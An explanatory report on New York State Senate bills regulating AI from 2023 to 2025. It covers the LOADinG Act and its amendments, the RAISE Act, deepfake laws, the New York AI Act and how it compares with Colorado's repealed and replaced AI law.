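# New York's Senate technology bills on AI, 2023 to 2025: what became law and how far other states followed

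## The committee, its sponsors and how a bill becomes law in New York

The Internet and Technology Committee of the New York State Senate, the upper house of the state's legislature, is the first to consider most Senate bills on technology. Between 2023 and 2025, its members sponsored many of New York's bills to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Two of the best known became law. The LOADinG Act of 2024 governs how state agencies use software to make decisions about people, and the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Other bills passed only the Senate, or passed both houses and were vetoed. California and Colorado were legislating on the same subjects during this period. Determining whether New York led or followed them requires comparing dates and final texts, and New York's final text often differs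 from the one the legislature first voted on.

Diane Savino chaired the committee in 2022, according to the New York State Senate's *Annual Report 2022* (2022). Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat from New York City, took over in 2023. Parry (2023) reported that by June of that year Gonzalez had passed a first bill, on the recovery of online accounts. The other Democrats on the committee in 2025 were Andrew Gounardes, Michelle Hinchey, Kevin Parker and Sean Ryan, and the Republicans were Daniel Stec and Mark Walczyk.

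The New York State Senate's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) on the committee lists its remit as matters under four bodies of state law (State Technology, Economic Development, Executive and General Business), including the internet, computers, cybersecurity, forensics, DNA databases and the state broadband office. The list does not name AI, which falls under technology, but an AI bill can go to another committee if it touches another field. In 2024 Gonzalez and Parker each had a bill on synthetic media in political campaigns, and both bills went to the Elections Committee. The New York State Senate's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) on that committee shows both still in the Rules Committee at the end of the year.

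The committee met only four times in the 2025 session, but it can act on many bills at once. In February 2026, the New York State Senate website announced that the committee had passed 11 bills, including one to ban AI chatbots for minors. The committee also holds hearings, such as one on 15 January 2026 about AI in high-risk decisions.

### From referral to a vote in both houses

Gonzalez's S9450A, a 2024 bill, took the ordinary route. It would have required operators of generative AI systems to warn users that the answers may be wrong. The New York State Senate record of the bill starts on 15 May, when it was referred to the committee. On 21 May the committee "reported" the bill, which means it voted to send it towards the Senate floor. After two more procedural steps, the bill reached third reading, the stage at which senators vote, on 23 May. Gonzalez amended it on 3 June, and the Senate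 passed it by 61 votes to 0 on 6 June.

The Assembly, the lower house, received the bill the same day, sent it to its Ways and Means Committee, substituted it for the Assembly's own version and put it on the calendar, but never voted on it. In 2025 Gonzalez introduced a bill for a similar notice, S934A. The Senate passed that one too and the Assembly again did not, so a unanimous Senate vote is a weak predictor of whether a bill will pass the Assembly.

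Senate leaders can also bypass a committee vote by discharging a bill, which means taking it from its committee and handing it to the Rules Committee, which can put it on the floor. The New York State Senate (2023) reports that Rules has wide discretion and may meet at any time. In 2023 it received 960 bills, 479 of which passed both houses. The New York State Senate Democratic Majority's *Legislative Wrap-Up 2024* (2024) puts the total passed by both houses in 2023 at 896, so more than half seem to have gone through Rules. Many of these were short laws that clarified or postponed an earlier one, but it is still routine for a bill to go through Rules. Bills can also stall there. Four that the technology committee reported in 2025 were still in Rules at the end of the year, including two by Gonzalez on liability for chatbots.

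### The governor's desk

A bill that has passed both houses can wait months before it goes to the governor. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) explains the timetable. The state constitution gives the governor 10 days to act, not counting Sundays, or 30 days if the bill arrives while the legislature is out of session. It sets no deadline for the legislature to send the bill. If the Senate passed it first, the sponsor can ask to have it held, and by long custom the legislature waits until the governor requests it. For contested bills, that request often comes in December. Both houses passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023; Hochul asked for it on 22 December and vetoed it.

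S929, a health data privacy bill, waited even longer. Both houses had passed it by 22 January 2025, but it didn't reach Hochul until 8 December, and she vetoed it on 19 December, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 929*.

Hochul can sign a bill, veto it, let it become law without her signature, or negotiate changes to it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds majority, but Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) judged that unlikely because the Senate majority no longer had enough votes. The law firm counted 856 bills passed in the 2025 session. After the December rush, City & State (2025) reported that Hochul had signed 713 bills and vetoed 140.

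The bargaining produces chapter amendments. Each new law in New York gets a chapter number for its year, and a chapter amendment is a second law that changes one the governor has just signed. The governor says what has to change, the sponsor and legislative leaders agree, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the changes in its next session. The New York City Bar Association's *Governor Wraps Up Year-End Bill Actions* (2025) explains that an approval memo published with the signature usually means a chapter amendment is coming. Hochul spent the last weeks of 2025 negotiating such changes, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025). MultiState estimates that she has used chapter amendments for roughly one bill in seven, more than any earlier governor, with changes that range from technical fixes to greatly weakening the bill.

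No law obliges the legislature to pass the amendments it promised once the governor has signed a bill, but no legislature has yet broken such a promise. The closest test came in 2019, when Democrats took the Senate from the Republicans and inherited the old majority's promises. They passed six chapter amendments to bills from 2018. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) points out that the original bills had passed with unanimous or nearly unanimous support, so the test was a mild one.

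The governor has most of the leverage in these talks. A sponsor who refuses the changes risks a veto that the legislature probably cannot override, and would then have to get the bill through both houses again. The signed version of a New York bill is therefore a poor basis for comparison with another state's law. For example, Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with an approval memo, which BillTrack50 lists as number 76, and the legislature rewrote the act in March 2026.

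### Laws made in the budget

Some measures bypass this process and become law through the state budget. The governor proposes a budget every year, and budget bills can change ordinary law as well as authorize spending. Legislators negotiate over the whole package and then vote on large pieces of it at once, so the roll call is weak evidence of support for any single item.

New York enacted rules on AI deepfakes through the budget in 2024, while Gonzalez's separate bill on deepfakes in campaigns stayed in the Rules Committee. A sponsor can also pursue a proposal both as a separate bill and through the budget. The New York State Senate marks S657A, an Elections Committee bill to create a database of voting records, as both passed by the Senate and "In the Budget", but does not count it among the bills that passed both houses.

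### The committee's count for 2025

The New York State Senate gives the committee's tally for 2025: 72 bills referred, 23 reported, 15 passed by the Senate and 2 passed by both houses. Fewer than 3% of the bills referred passed both houses. The table also gives 2024 figures for the Elections Committee and the Codes Committee, which handles criminal law, for comparison. The Codes figures come from the New York State Senate's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) on that committee. The table's percentages are shares of the bills referred.

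| | Internet and Technology, 2025 | Elections, 2024 | Codes, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 72 | 226 | over 600 |
| Reported | 23 (32%) | 48 (21%) | 95 (under 16%) |
| Passed by the Senate | 15 (21%) | 40 (18%) | 67 (under 12%) |
| Passed by both houses | 2 (2.8%) | 7 (3.1%) | 9 (under 1.5%) |

The comparison is rough because the years differ and 2024 was the second year of a two-year session, when bills from the first year are still alive. The Codes figure of nine is also doubtful, because the same report's table of bills that passed both houses has 14 entries, which would make the share a little over 2% at most. Still, a success rate of 2% or 3% looks normal for a Senate committee, and this one voted out a larger share of its bills than the other two did.

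The committee's counts for 2023 and 2024 are harder to find. The closest substitute for 2024 is the New York State Senate Democratic Majority's list of six "significant" technology bills that passed both houses, including the LOADinG Act and two laws on children's use of social media. The list is a selection by the majority's own staff, not a full count, so it is not enough to conclude that 2025 was a worse year.

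The two bills in the 2025 tally are S4505 and S7599C. S4505, by Gounardes, requires warning labels on social media platforms. The version that passed covered addictive feeds, autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and push notifications. Hochul's announcement, reprinted in Orleans Hub's *NY will require warning labels on social media platforms for young users* (2025), lists only the first three as triggers for the labels under the chapter amendment. S7599C, by Gonzalez, deals with automated decisions by government agencies.

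### What the count leaves out

The tally of bills reported, and of those that went on to pass, omits the RAISE Act, the most prominent AI bill ever sent to the committee, because the committee never voted on it. Open States' *S 6953* records that the Senate referred the bill to the committee on 27 March 2025. Its sponsor amended it on 3 June and again on 9 June, sending it back to the committee each time. On 12 June the Senate discharged the bill to Rules and passed it. The same day, the Assembly sent it to Ways and Means, substituted it for its own version, passed it and returned it to the Senate, ready for the governor.

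Two other important bills left the committee in the same way. S1169, the New York AI Act, is Gonzalez's bill against discrimination by AI systems. Open States' *S 1169* shows that the bill was amended on 9 June 2025, discharged to Rules and passed by the Senate on 12 June, and then stopped in Ways and Means. On 21 January 2025, the Senate discharged S929 to Rules, which approved it by 16 to 3, and the full Senate passed it by 49 to 10. The Assembly passed it a day later.

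With these three added, at least 18 of the committee's 72 bills passed the Senate in 2025 (25%) and at least four passed both houses (5.6%). Hochul signed three of the four and vetoed S929. The true counts may be higher, since other bills could have left the committee the same way. The annual report is inconsistent about the three bills, listing them among the key bills the committee acted on but omitting them from its list of bills reported.

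A discharge does not mean that the committee opposed a bill; its own chair sponsored S1169. Timing is a likelier explanation. S1169 and the RAISE Act reached their final form three days before the vote, and S929 moved before the committee's first meeting of the year, which the New York State Senate's *Internet and Technology* page dates to 10 February. In 2026 the committee did vote on S1169, and reported it to the Finance Committee on 21 May, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*. The Senate then discharged the bill from Finance and passed it for a second time on 3 June, according to FastDemocracy.

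### Who gets the credit

Several people and organisations can claim credit for a single law, S4505, and their claims can all be true because they concern different things. The committee reported the bill, Gounardes carried it in the Senate and Nily Rozic carried it in the Assembly. Common Sense Media's *In Major Win for NY Kids and Families* (2025) states that the organisation sponsored the legislation. Governor Hochul announced it as part of her work on young people's mental health.

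The committee voted out S4505 and S7599C, so it can take credit for those laws in that narrow sense. It did not vote out the RAISE Act. Credit for that law belongs first to its sponsors, Gounardes in the Senate and Alex Bores in the Assembly, and to the leaders who moved it through both houses in a day. Its passage is good evidence of the influence of the committee's members, but very little evidence of the influence of the committee as a body. The two are easy to confuse because the members write so many of the bills. Gonzalez alone sponsored 11 of the 24 on the annual report's list of reported bills. That list is one longer than the official total, apparently because it includes a bill that another committee had sent to this one.

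Of the 15 Senate-passed bills in the committee's tally, 13 had not passed the Assembly by the end of 2025. Across all subjects in 2024, the Senate passed 1,679 bills, of which 805, or 48%, also passed the Assembly. The committee's bills did much worse, even with the RAISE Act and S929 included. Most technology bills never pass the Senate, and those that do usually stop in the Assembly, mostly without a vote that would show who opposed them.

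Hochul's role was largest where a chapter amendment changed the substance of a bill, or where the measure came through the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes the December decisions as part of her long habit of balancing policies that labour unions back against those that industry wants. The Senate majority's wrap-up repeatedly says that the Senate fought for and won budget measures, but the governor had proposed the budget and the Assembly had to agree to it, so both could make the same claim.

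## 2023 and 2024: deepfakes, children's feeds and AI in state agencies

The first of these bills to become law were narrow. New York made it a crime in 2019 to publish intimate images of someone without consent, and Michelle Hinchey's S1042 extended it to deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio faked with software. The enacted text on the New York State Senate website requires intent to harm the victim's emotional, financial or physical welfare. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the publisher must also have known, or had reason to know, that the person shown did not consent. The law covers any realistic alteration that uses other people's images or computer-generated ones.

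The New York Civil Liberties Union (2023) urged senators to reject S1042, arguing that it unconstitutionally made publication a crime, but the Senate passed it 61 to 0 in May 2023. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey Bill to Ban Non-Consensual Deepfake Images Signed into Law* (2023), offenders face up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, and victims can sue. That right to sue seems to rest on older law, because the enacted version changes only the penal law. The bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *S. 1042* (2023), would also have amended the civil rights law.

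The 2024 budget rules on deepfakes in political communications, which Hochul had proposed, require disclosure but do not ban deepfakes. Greenberg Traurig's *NY Law Amended to Restrict AI Deceptive Practices in Elections* explains that they first applied to anyone who knew, or should have known, that a political communication contained deceptive AI material. A bill by Gonzalez, S9678, narrowed the rules within months. LegiScan's *NY S09678* shows that the duty now applies only to those with "actual knowledge" of the deception, so a group that carelessly passes on a fake has no duty to label it. According to Plural's *S 9678*, the Senate passed the bill on 6 June 2024, the Assembly passed it the next day, and Hochul signed it on 28 June. A later Assembly bill would replace the disclosure duty with a ban.

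Hochul also signed Gounardes's S7694 in June 2024. The law requires social media platforms to get a parent's consent before giving users under 18 an "addictive feed", one that selects posts using data about the user. California enacted a similar law, SB 976, that September, and its definition of an addictive feed follows New York's almost word for word. California legislators had introduced SB 976 in January, before New York's bill passed, so they probably worked from the bill rather than the law.

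The Senate passed the New York Privacy Act by 44 to 18 in 2023 and by 41 to 19 in 2024, but it did not become law. The act would have given residents rights over the personal data that companies hold about them. It would have applied to a large share of businesses and, unlike Hinchey's bill, it divided the Senate.

### The LOADinG Act as signed

The LOADinG Act covered the state's own software. Gonzalez introduced it in 2023, Steven Otis carried it in the Assembly, and Hochul signed it on 21 December 2024. The signed text, the New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2024), defined an automated decision-making system as any software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI to "automate, support, or replace" human decisions. The definition included programs that apply fixed rules as well as machine learning. It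 excluded spreadsheets, spellcheckers and similar tools unless they materially affected anyone's rights, benefits, safety or welfare.

Agencies could buy or use such a system only with "meaningful human review" if the task involved delivering public assistance, materially affected a person's rights, liberties, safety or welfare, or affected a statutory or constitutional right. The reviewer had to understand the system's limits, be trained in it, and have the power to approve, deny or change its decisions.

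The New York State AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, claimed that AI tools already helped decide applications for public housing, public assistance and unemployment insurance, according to Silicon UK's *New York Agencies Must Publish AI Assessments Under New Law*. If a state agency used software to score applications for cash assistance and recommend which to refuse, the act as signed would have required a trained official to oversee the recommendations. Before launch, the agency would also have had to complete an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, algorithms, training data and use of personal data, with tests for accuracy, bias, security and misuse. It would have had to send the assessment to the governor and the leaders of both houses at least 30 days before launch. It would also have had to publish the assessment online, with some redactions, and complete a new one every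 two years and before any material change. If an assessment found biased outcomes, the agency would have had to stop using the software and anything it had produced.

The applicant would have benefited less directly. The assessment had to describe the agency's procedure, "if any", for notifying people about the software, but the act did not require the agency to have one. The act also contained no penalty and no private right of action, which would have let individuals sue under it.

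State employees got stronger protections. An agency's use of a system could not lead to dismissal, displacement, shorter hours or lower pay, and the agency could not transfer employees' existing or future duties to the system.

### What the first amendment removed

The duties on human review and impact assessments were due to start a year after the act was signed, but they never took effect. On 14 February 2025 Hochul signed a chapter amendment that deleted both. Byte Back, a newsletter on privacy law, had listed them as two of the original act's three main parts; the third was job protection. But the Empire Center, an Albany think tank that campaigns for leaner government, had understood Hochul's approval message as a request for technical changes.

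The amending text, the New York State Assembly's *A. 433*, replaced them with two disclosure duties. State agencies must publish a yearly list of the tools they use to make employment decisions, such as hiring, pay and dismissal. The Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), which runs the state's computing, must publish a yearly inventory of agencies' AI systems that "directly impact the public". The amendment kept the job protections but allowed agencies to give future duties to software and set the protections to expire on 1 July 2028.

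Under the act, the cash-assistance software must be listed in the inventory only if it counts as AI. The amended definition excludes basic automation, so a program that refuses everyone above a fixed income limit would probably be exempt, while one that learned its scoring from past cases would not. The act does not require anyone to review the software's recommendations or test it for bias. The applicant's remaining protection is indirect. If state caseworkers decide these applications now, the agency cannot transfer that job to an AI system, but it can let the system advise them.

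### The audit and a second attempt

Seven weeks after the amendment, on 3 April 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of AI in state government. Spectrum News' *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) lists the four agencies audited: the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2024, before the LOADinG Act. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, the state's eight-page AI policy had two sentences on managing bias, and ITS had no inventory of the AI in use. None of the four agencies had formal requirements for human oversight or had audited its AI for accuracy and bias. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although ITS had determined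 otherwise.

The amended act addressed the missing inventory but not human oversight or bias testing, which the original act would have required.

Gonzalez's S7599C tried to bring much of this back. LegiScan's *NY S07599* records votes of 6 to 1 in committee, 59 to 0 in the Senate and 143 to 2 in the Assembly. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 as chapter 711. Its text, in the New York State Assembly's *A. 8295-D* (2025), restored impact assessments almost word for word and added public lists and a central inventory of automated decision-making tools. It applied to counties, cities, towns, school districts and the state and city universities as well as state agencies. Oddly, the bill defined human review and required assessments for tools "permitted" with it, but did not specify when an agency needed it.

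Bloomberg Government reported at the signing that the measure aimed to make bodies from law enforcement to school districts disclose details of their AI use. Eight weeks later, a chapter amendment removed most of those requirements. The first three sections of the amendment, the New York State Assembly's *A. 9487* (2026), repeal the assessments, the lists, the tool inventory and a one-off report to the legislature on existing tools. Gonzalez sponsored the companion bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026). According to PRIA's *New York S 8831*, it passed the Senate by 55 to 1 and the Assembly on 21 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 13 February. The assessments had been due to start in December 2026, so this was the second time in two years that the legislature had enacted them and then repealed them before they applied to anyone.

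By contrast, the amendment expanded job protections. S7599C as signed named employees of school boards and public universities, but its clauses on schools barred only the transfer of duties that state employees perform, apparently because of a copying error. The amendment corrected this and added employees of counties, cities, towns, villages and special districts.

| | LOADinG Act, December 2024 | After amendment, February 2025 | With S7599C, December 2025 | After amendment, February 2026 |
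|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Required | None | Defined, with no separate duty | None |
| Impact assessments | Required | None | Required | None |
| Disclosure of tools | One report to the legislature on existing systems | AI inventory; state agencies' employment tools | Also lists and an inventory of other decision-making tools | AI inventory; employment tools, including those of local bodies and public universities |
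| Employees named in job protections | State | State | State, school boards, public universities | Also local government |
| Duties that cannot move to software | Existing and future | Existing | Existing | Existing |

The amendment repeals both the duty to publish lists and the inventory outright, and its wording is more authoritative than the online code. In a revision of 27 February 2026, the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated decision-making tools by government agencies* (2026) still shows the duty to publish lists as running until July 2028, and its *Automated decision-making tool inventory* (2026) shows the same end date for the inventory.

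Local bodies and public universities have to list their employment tools, but only "to the extent feasible", according to the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by covered entities* (2026). Their first lists are due on 30 December 2026.

### What agencies have published

ITS published the first AI inventory on 30 December 2025. The State of New York's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) lists each system's agency, vendor, product, main capability and purpose. It covers 19 programs from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). The programs range from Google Translate to companion robots for older people.

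The list is incomplete. It omits the motor vehicle department's facial recognition system, which the Comptroller had criticised eight months earlier, and chatbots at seven or more county social services departments. It also omits the State Police, who use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats, according to state contract records. ITS Director Dru Rai told a budget hearing in February 2026 that the list was probably "smaller than it should be", and ITS had not independently checked the entries. Agencies can ask ITS to leave systems off the list for privacy or safety reasons, and ITS has not disclosed how many it left off.

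Gonzalez blamed Hochul for watering down the original transparency rules. That criticism is fair about the assessments. New York Focus also points to the state's power to redact the inventory, but the bill that Gonzalez got through the legislature already allowed redactions. Unlike the inventory law, though, that bill would have required agencies to publish an explanation with each redacted assessment.

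ITS revised its AI policy in June 2026. Agencies must still assess the risks of their tools, but some agencies, including the Labor Department, no longer have to do so together with ITS. The Labor Department uses Eightfold, a job-matching platform facing a lawsuit over its screening practices, and has completed a risk assessment of it. The next inventory is due on 30 December 2026.

### Whether New York was first

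Connecticut required an inventory of government AI before New York did. The State of Connecticut's *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory* (2025) cites a law, in force since 1 July 2023, that requires a yearly inventory of every AI system any state agency uses. That law took effect almost 18 months before Hochul signed the LOADinG Act, and it covers systems whether or not they directly affect the public. New York did not lead on impact assessments either, since its own never took effect.

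The claim is stronger for jobs. The Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), one of the state's large public unions, said "no other state" had protections similar to those in the 2024 act. Gonzalez was more cautious, telling *The New York Times* that few American bills were comparable, especially on preventing job losses. Both had an interest in saying so, but the Empire Center, which opposed the act, quoted the union's claim without disputing it. It replied that other states had good reason to hold back.

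### Jobs and efficiency

The Empire Center regards the act as a gift to public employee unions and its stated concerns about ethics and accuracy as pretexts. It argues that the state has long benefited from replacing clerical work with technology. State office and clerical jobs fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to about 14,700 in 2023, and automated tolls replaced around 2,000 collectors while improving safety, air quality and travel times. The center argues that rules against moving work to software would make services slower and more expensive.

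The Public Employees Federation, which represents 54,000 professional, scientific and technical workers, based its support on oversight as well as jobs. Its president, Wayne Spence, hoped the law would "bring transparency" and called it a rational approach to managing the workforce (Public Employees Federation, 2024). The union again stressed the need for close monitoring in its letter asking Hochul to sign S7599C (Public Employees Federation, 2025).

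The Empire Center wrote before the act was first amended, and its efficiency argument is weaker against the current law. Agencies may give future duties to AI, and the amended definition excludes basic automation, which probably covers much of the office technology behind the fall in clerical jobs. The figures also predate the act, so they are not evidence that it has slowed any service. But the ban on transferring existing duties still constrains agencies. An agency that found an AI system faster and more accurate than its staff at checking licence renewals could not give it that work, even if the agency found other jobs for everyone affected.

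The Empire Center's charge about who benefits has held up better. Both amendments removed the rules that would have protected the public from bad automated decisions. The first also cut back the job protections, but the second extended them to more workers. CSEA's *Legislative Victory* (2026) celebrates the result as protecting employees of local governments, school districts and the state university from displacement.

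## 2025: bills on private companies' AI, and the comparison with Colorado

The LOADinG Act applied only to government. Gonzalez's New York AI Act (S1169) would have regulated private companies that use AI to make important decisions about people, such as landlords who screen tenants and employers who sort job applications. The Senate passed it on 12 June 2025 by 51 votes to 8, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*, but the Assembly never held a floor vote. Colorado enacted a law on the same subject, SB 24-205, in May 2024 but repealed it two years later, before it took effect.

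### How the New York AI Act would have worked

Most of the bill's duties applied to "high-risk" AI. The New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), as passed by the Senate, defines a system as high-risk if it is a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", meaning one that significantly affects someone's access to work, education, housing, health care, family planning, financial services or legal services, or one about law enforcement. A factor is substantial if it could change the outcome, so software that only advises a human can count. The definition also covers a much vaguer category, any AI system with a material impact on a person's rights, safety or welfare.

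Under the bill, a landlord who uses AI to score people applying for a flat, for example, is a "deployer", and the company that built the software is the "developer". The landlord would have had to tell applicants about the software at least five business days before using it. Applicants could then have opted out and had a person decide within 45 days, or waived the five-day wait if time was short.

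An applicant could have either opted out of the software's use or appealed the decision afterwards, but not both. Within five days of the decision, the landlord would have had to disclose the use of AI and explain how to contest the result, add information and request human review. The landlord would then have had 45 days to answer an appeal, with one extension of the same length. A human would have had to review a score only if the applicant asked.

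The bill would have required both companies to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination by the software, run a risk management program and file regular reports with the attorney general. The developer's report would have covered the system's intended uses and training data, and the landlord's report would have covered the risk of discrimination and the costs and benefits to tenants. The attorney general would have published the reports and audits online, with redactions. A developer could have avoided most of these duties if every customer agreed in writing not to use the system for high-risk purposes and the developer took steps to prevent such use.

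Each company also needed an independent audit within six months of launch. Developers then needed one every year, and deployers needed a second within a year and another every two years after that. A company could not use an auditor that had done other work for it in the previous 12 months, or make the auditor's fee depend on the result. Gonzalez's first version, introduced in January as the New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), was stricter. It required an audit before launch and barred developers from selling a high-risk system until an auditor had found that it did not discriminate.

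The attorney general could seek court orders and penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Under the bill, anyone harmed by a breach of the rules on notices, appeals, audits, reports or risk management could also sue. If the company asked the court to dismiss the case early, the court had to presume that the AI system had broken the law and caused the harm. The company could rebut this presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence", and an audit alone would not be enough.

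### What New York took from Colorado

The two measures share a basic design. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes the Colorado law's main duties as reasonable care by developers and deployers of high-risk systems, annual impact assessments and risk management programs. Colorado also required notice to consumers and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. S1169 does not credit Colorado, and other states' bills used the same vocabulary, so the shared terms do not prove copying. But Gonzalez's first version banned high-risk systems that discriminate, and the June 2025 amendment replaced that ban with Colorado's standard of reasonable care.

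New York's bill went further than Colorado's law on several points. Colorado relied on companies' own assessments and required no outside audit. The law had no general opt-out of its own and left enforcement to the attorney general. It exempted small deployers from some duties, while New York's bill did not. Colorado's definition of discrimination covered "unlawful" differences in treatment that result from AI, whereas New York's covered "unjustified" differences to which AI contributes.

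A Colorado company that met the law's requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, while a New York company facing a private suit had to overcome a presumption against it. Colorado was stricter in one respect, because companies had to notify the attorney general when they discovered discrimination, while New York relied on scheduled reports.

### Industry's objections and Gonzalez's reply

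The committee heard arguments for and against S1169 on 15 January 2026. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) summarises the hearing from the point of view of the bill's sponsor, but sets out the objections in detail.

Opponents objected most to the prospect of lawsuits. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, which represents 550 technology companies, predicted that small organisations would give up AI to avoid the risk of being sued. Alex Peña of the Partnership for New York City, a business group, argued that companies would feel pressure to settle before anyone knew what the bill's standards meant.

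The Business Council's *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* (2026) adds that litigation already costs each New York household $7,027 a year, but that figure covers lawsuits of every kind and is not an estimate of the bill's cost. The Business Council also calls the presumption "guilty until proven innocent", which is an overstatement because the presumption applied only to motions to dismiss, and the person suing would still have had to prove the case at trial. Peña makes the stronger point that a company that cannot get a weak case dismissed early faces the cost of defending it, which is a reason to settle.

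Spyropoulos and Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance said there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards for audits. Spyropoulos feared companies would choose whichever auditor gave favourable results. Some of the bill's supporters also worried about standards. Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project said the federal risk framework that the bill relied on gave no way to tell whether a system passes or fails, and she wanted New York to write its own standard. Pensyl preferred internal impact assessments and was willing to have them made mandatory.

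Industry witnesses also argued that existing law bans discrimination. Gonzalez replied by citing cases the law had not prevented, including an Amazon tool that screened out women's CVs and a Meta advertising system that steered Black users towards lower-quality colleges. Spyropoulos proposed an alternative, testing by the attorney general's office with undercover applicants, and Gonzalez asked how it would have prevented those cases. When Peña called for more consultation first, Gonzalez asked when regulation would become appropriate, and he gave no date.

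Peña argued in written testimony that AI can be fairer than people because its inputs and outputs leave a record that someone can check. This argument is better, and it also supports audits, since the record helps only if someone checks it.

### Colorado's retreat

Chris Gilrein of TechNet, another industry group, told the hearing that Colorado was a warning. It was the only state with a broad law on AI discrimination, but had still not put it into force. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) says attempts to amend the law spanned two years and three legislative sessions. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

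Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The old law was due to start weeks later, on 30 June, and will now never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new one covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It drops the duty of reasonable care, and *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) lists risk management programs and annual impact assessments among the other duties it removes. People keep the right to get an explanation after an adverse decision, to correct their data and to get meaningful human review. Alston & Bird found no exemption for small businesses, which makes the new law broader in one way. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless a legal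 challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

Because the 2024 law never took effect, it provides no evidence on whether such duties reduce discrimination or, as critics predicted, hold back innovation. Its repeal does show how hard it is to keep these duties in law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing worries about overregulation, also seen in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay its own AI Act.

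Colorado kept the duties that help a person challenge a single decision, but removed those that made companies examine a system as a whole. That examination is how a company would find a pattern of discrimination that no single applicant can see. New York had already repealed similar assessment requirements for its own agencies twice.

### New York's 2026 rewrite

Fifteen days after Polis signed the repeal, Gonzalez amended S1169. The new text, *S. 1169--B*, drops the private right of action, the advance opt-out and the public database. It exempts state and local government and removes law enforcement from the list of consequential decisions. It still requires audits, but a company can meet that requirement with a satisfactory audit under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company can also use its own employee as auditor if an outside audit would cost more than 1% of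 the company's value.

Despite these large concessions to the critics, deployers would have to have a person review every consequential decision made with high-risk AI, whether or not anyone appealed. For an employer that rejects thousands of applicants with software, this could cost more than an audit. The bill also keeps the presumption against companies, now in cases that the state brings. Some private suits might remain possible too, because the bill treats a failure to take reasonable care as a breach of the state's Human Rights Law, under which individuals can already sue.

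| | Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | New York S1169A (June 2025) | New York S1169B (May 2026) | Colorado SB 26-189 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk programs | Yes, with exemptions for small deployers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | No | Yes | Yes, or in-house if too costly | No |
| Human review | On appeal, where feasible | On opt-out or appeal | Every decision, and on appeal | After an adverse decision |
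| Private right of action in the measure | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome | Repealed before it took effect | No Assembly vote | No Assembly vote | Due to start in January 2027 |

The Senate passed the new version on 3 June 2026 by 48 to 13, a narrower margin than the year before. Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) lists it among the proposals left for future years. New York followed Colorado on AI discrimination but has not enacted a law, although even its softened bill would require more of companies than Colorado now does.

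### The other bills of 2025

Several narrower bills also passed the Senate and failed in the Assembly. They included S934A, on accuracy warnings, and S933, which would have created a chief AI officer to set policy for state agencies. Gounardes's S6954A, which came closer to passing, would have required providers of AI content tools to attach data on the origin of images and other synthetic content, and barred social media platforms from deleting that data. TCAI's *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025) reports that the bill passed the Senate on 12 June and reached the last stage before an Assembly vote, but the session ended before the vote could be held.

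Gonzalez's two bills on chatbot liability, S5668 and S7263, stayed in the Rules Committee. S5668 would have made companies liable when a chatbot's misleading answers caused financial or other harm, and S7263 would have done the same for chatbots that pose as lawyers or other licensed professionals.

S929, which Hochul vetoed, would have required companies to get consent before using health data, including data from fitness apps that the federal health privacy law does not cover.

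### What became law by other routes

Some of these ideas had already become law through the budget. WSKG (2025) reported that the budget, passed in early May, included rules for AI companions, which are chatbots designed for social interaction. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct users to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least once a day and every three hours in a long conversation. The attorney general enforces the rules, and the penalties fund suicide prevention. The rules took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

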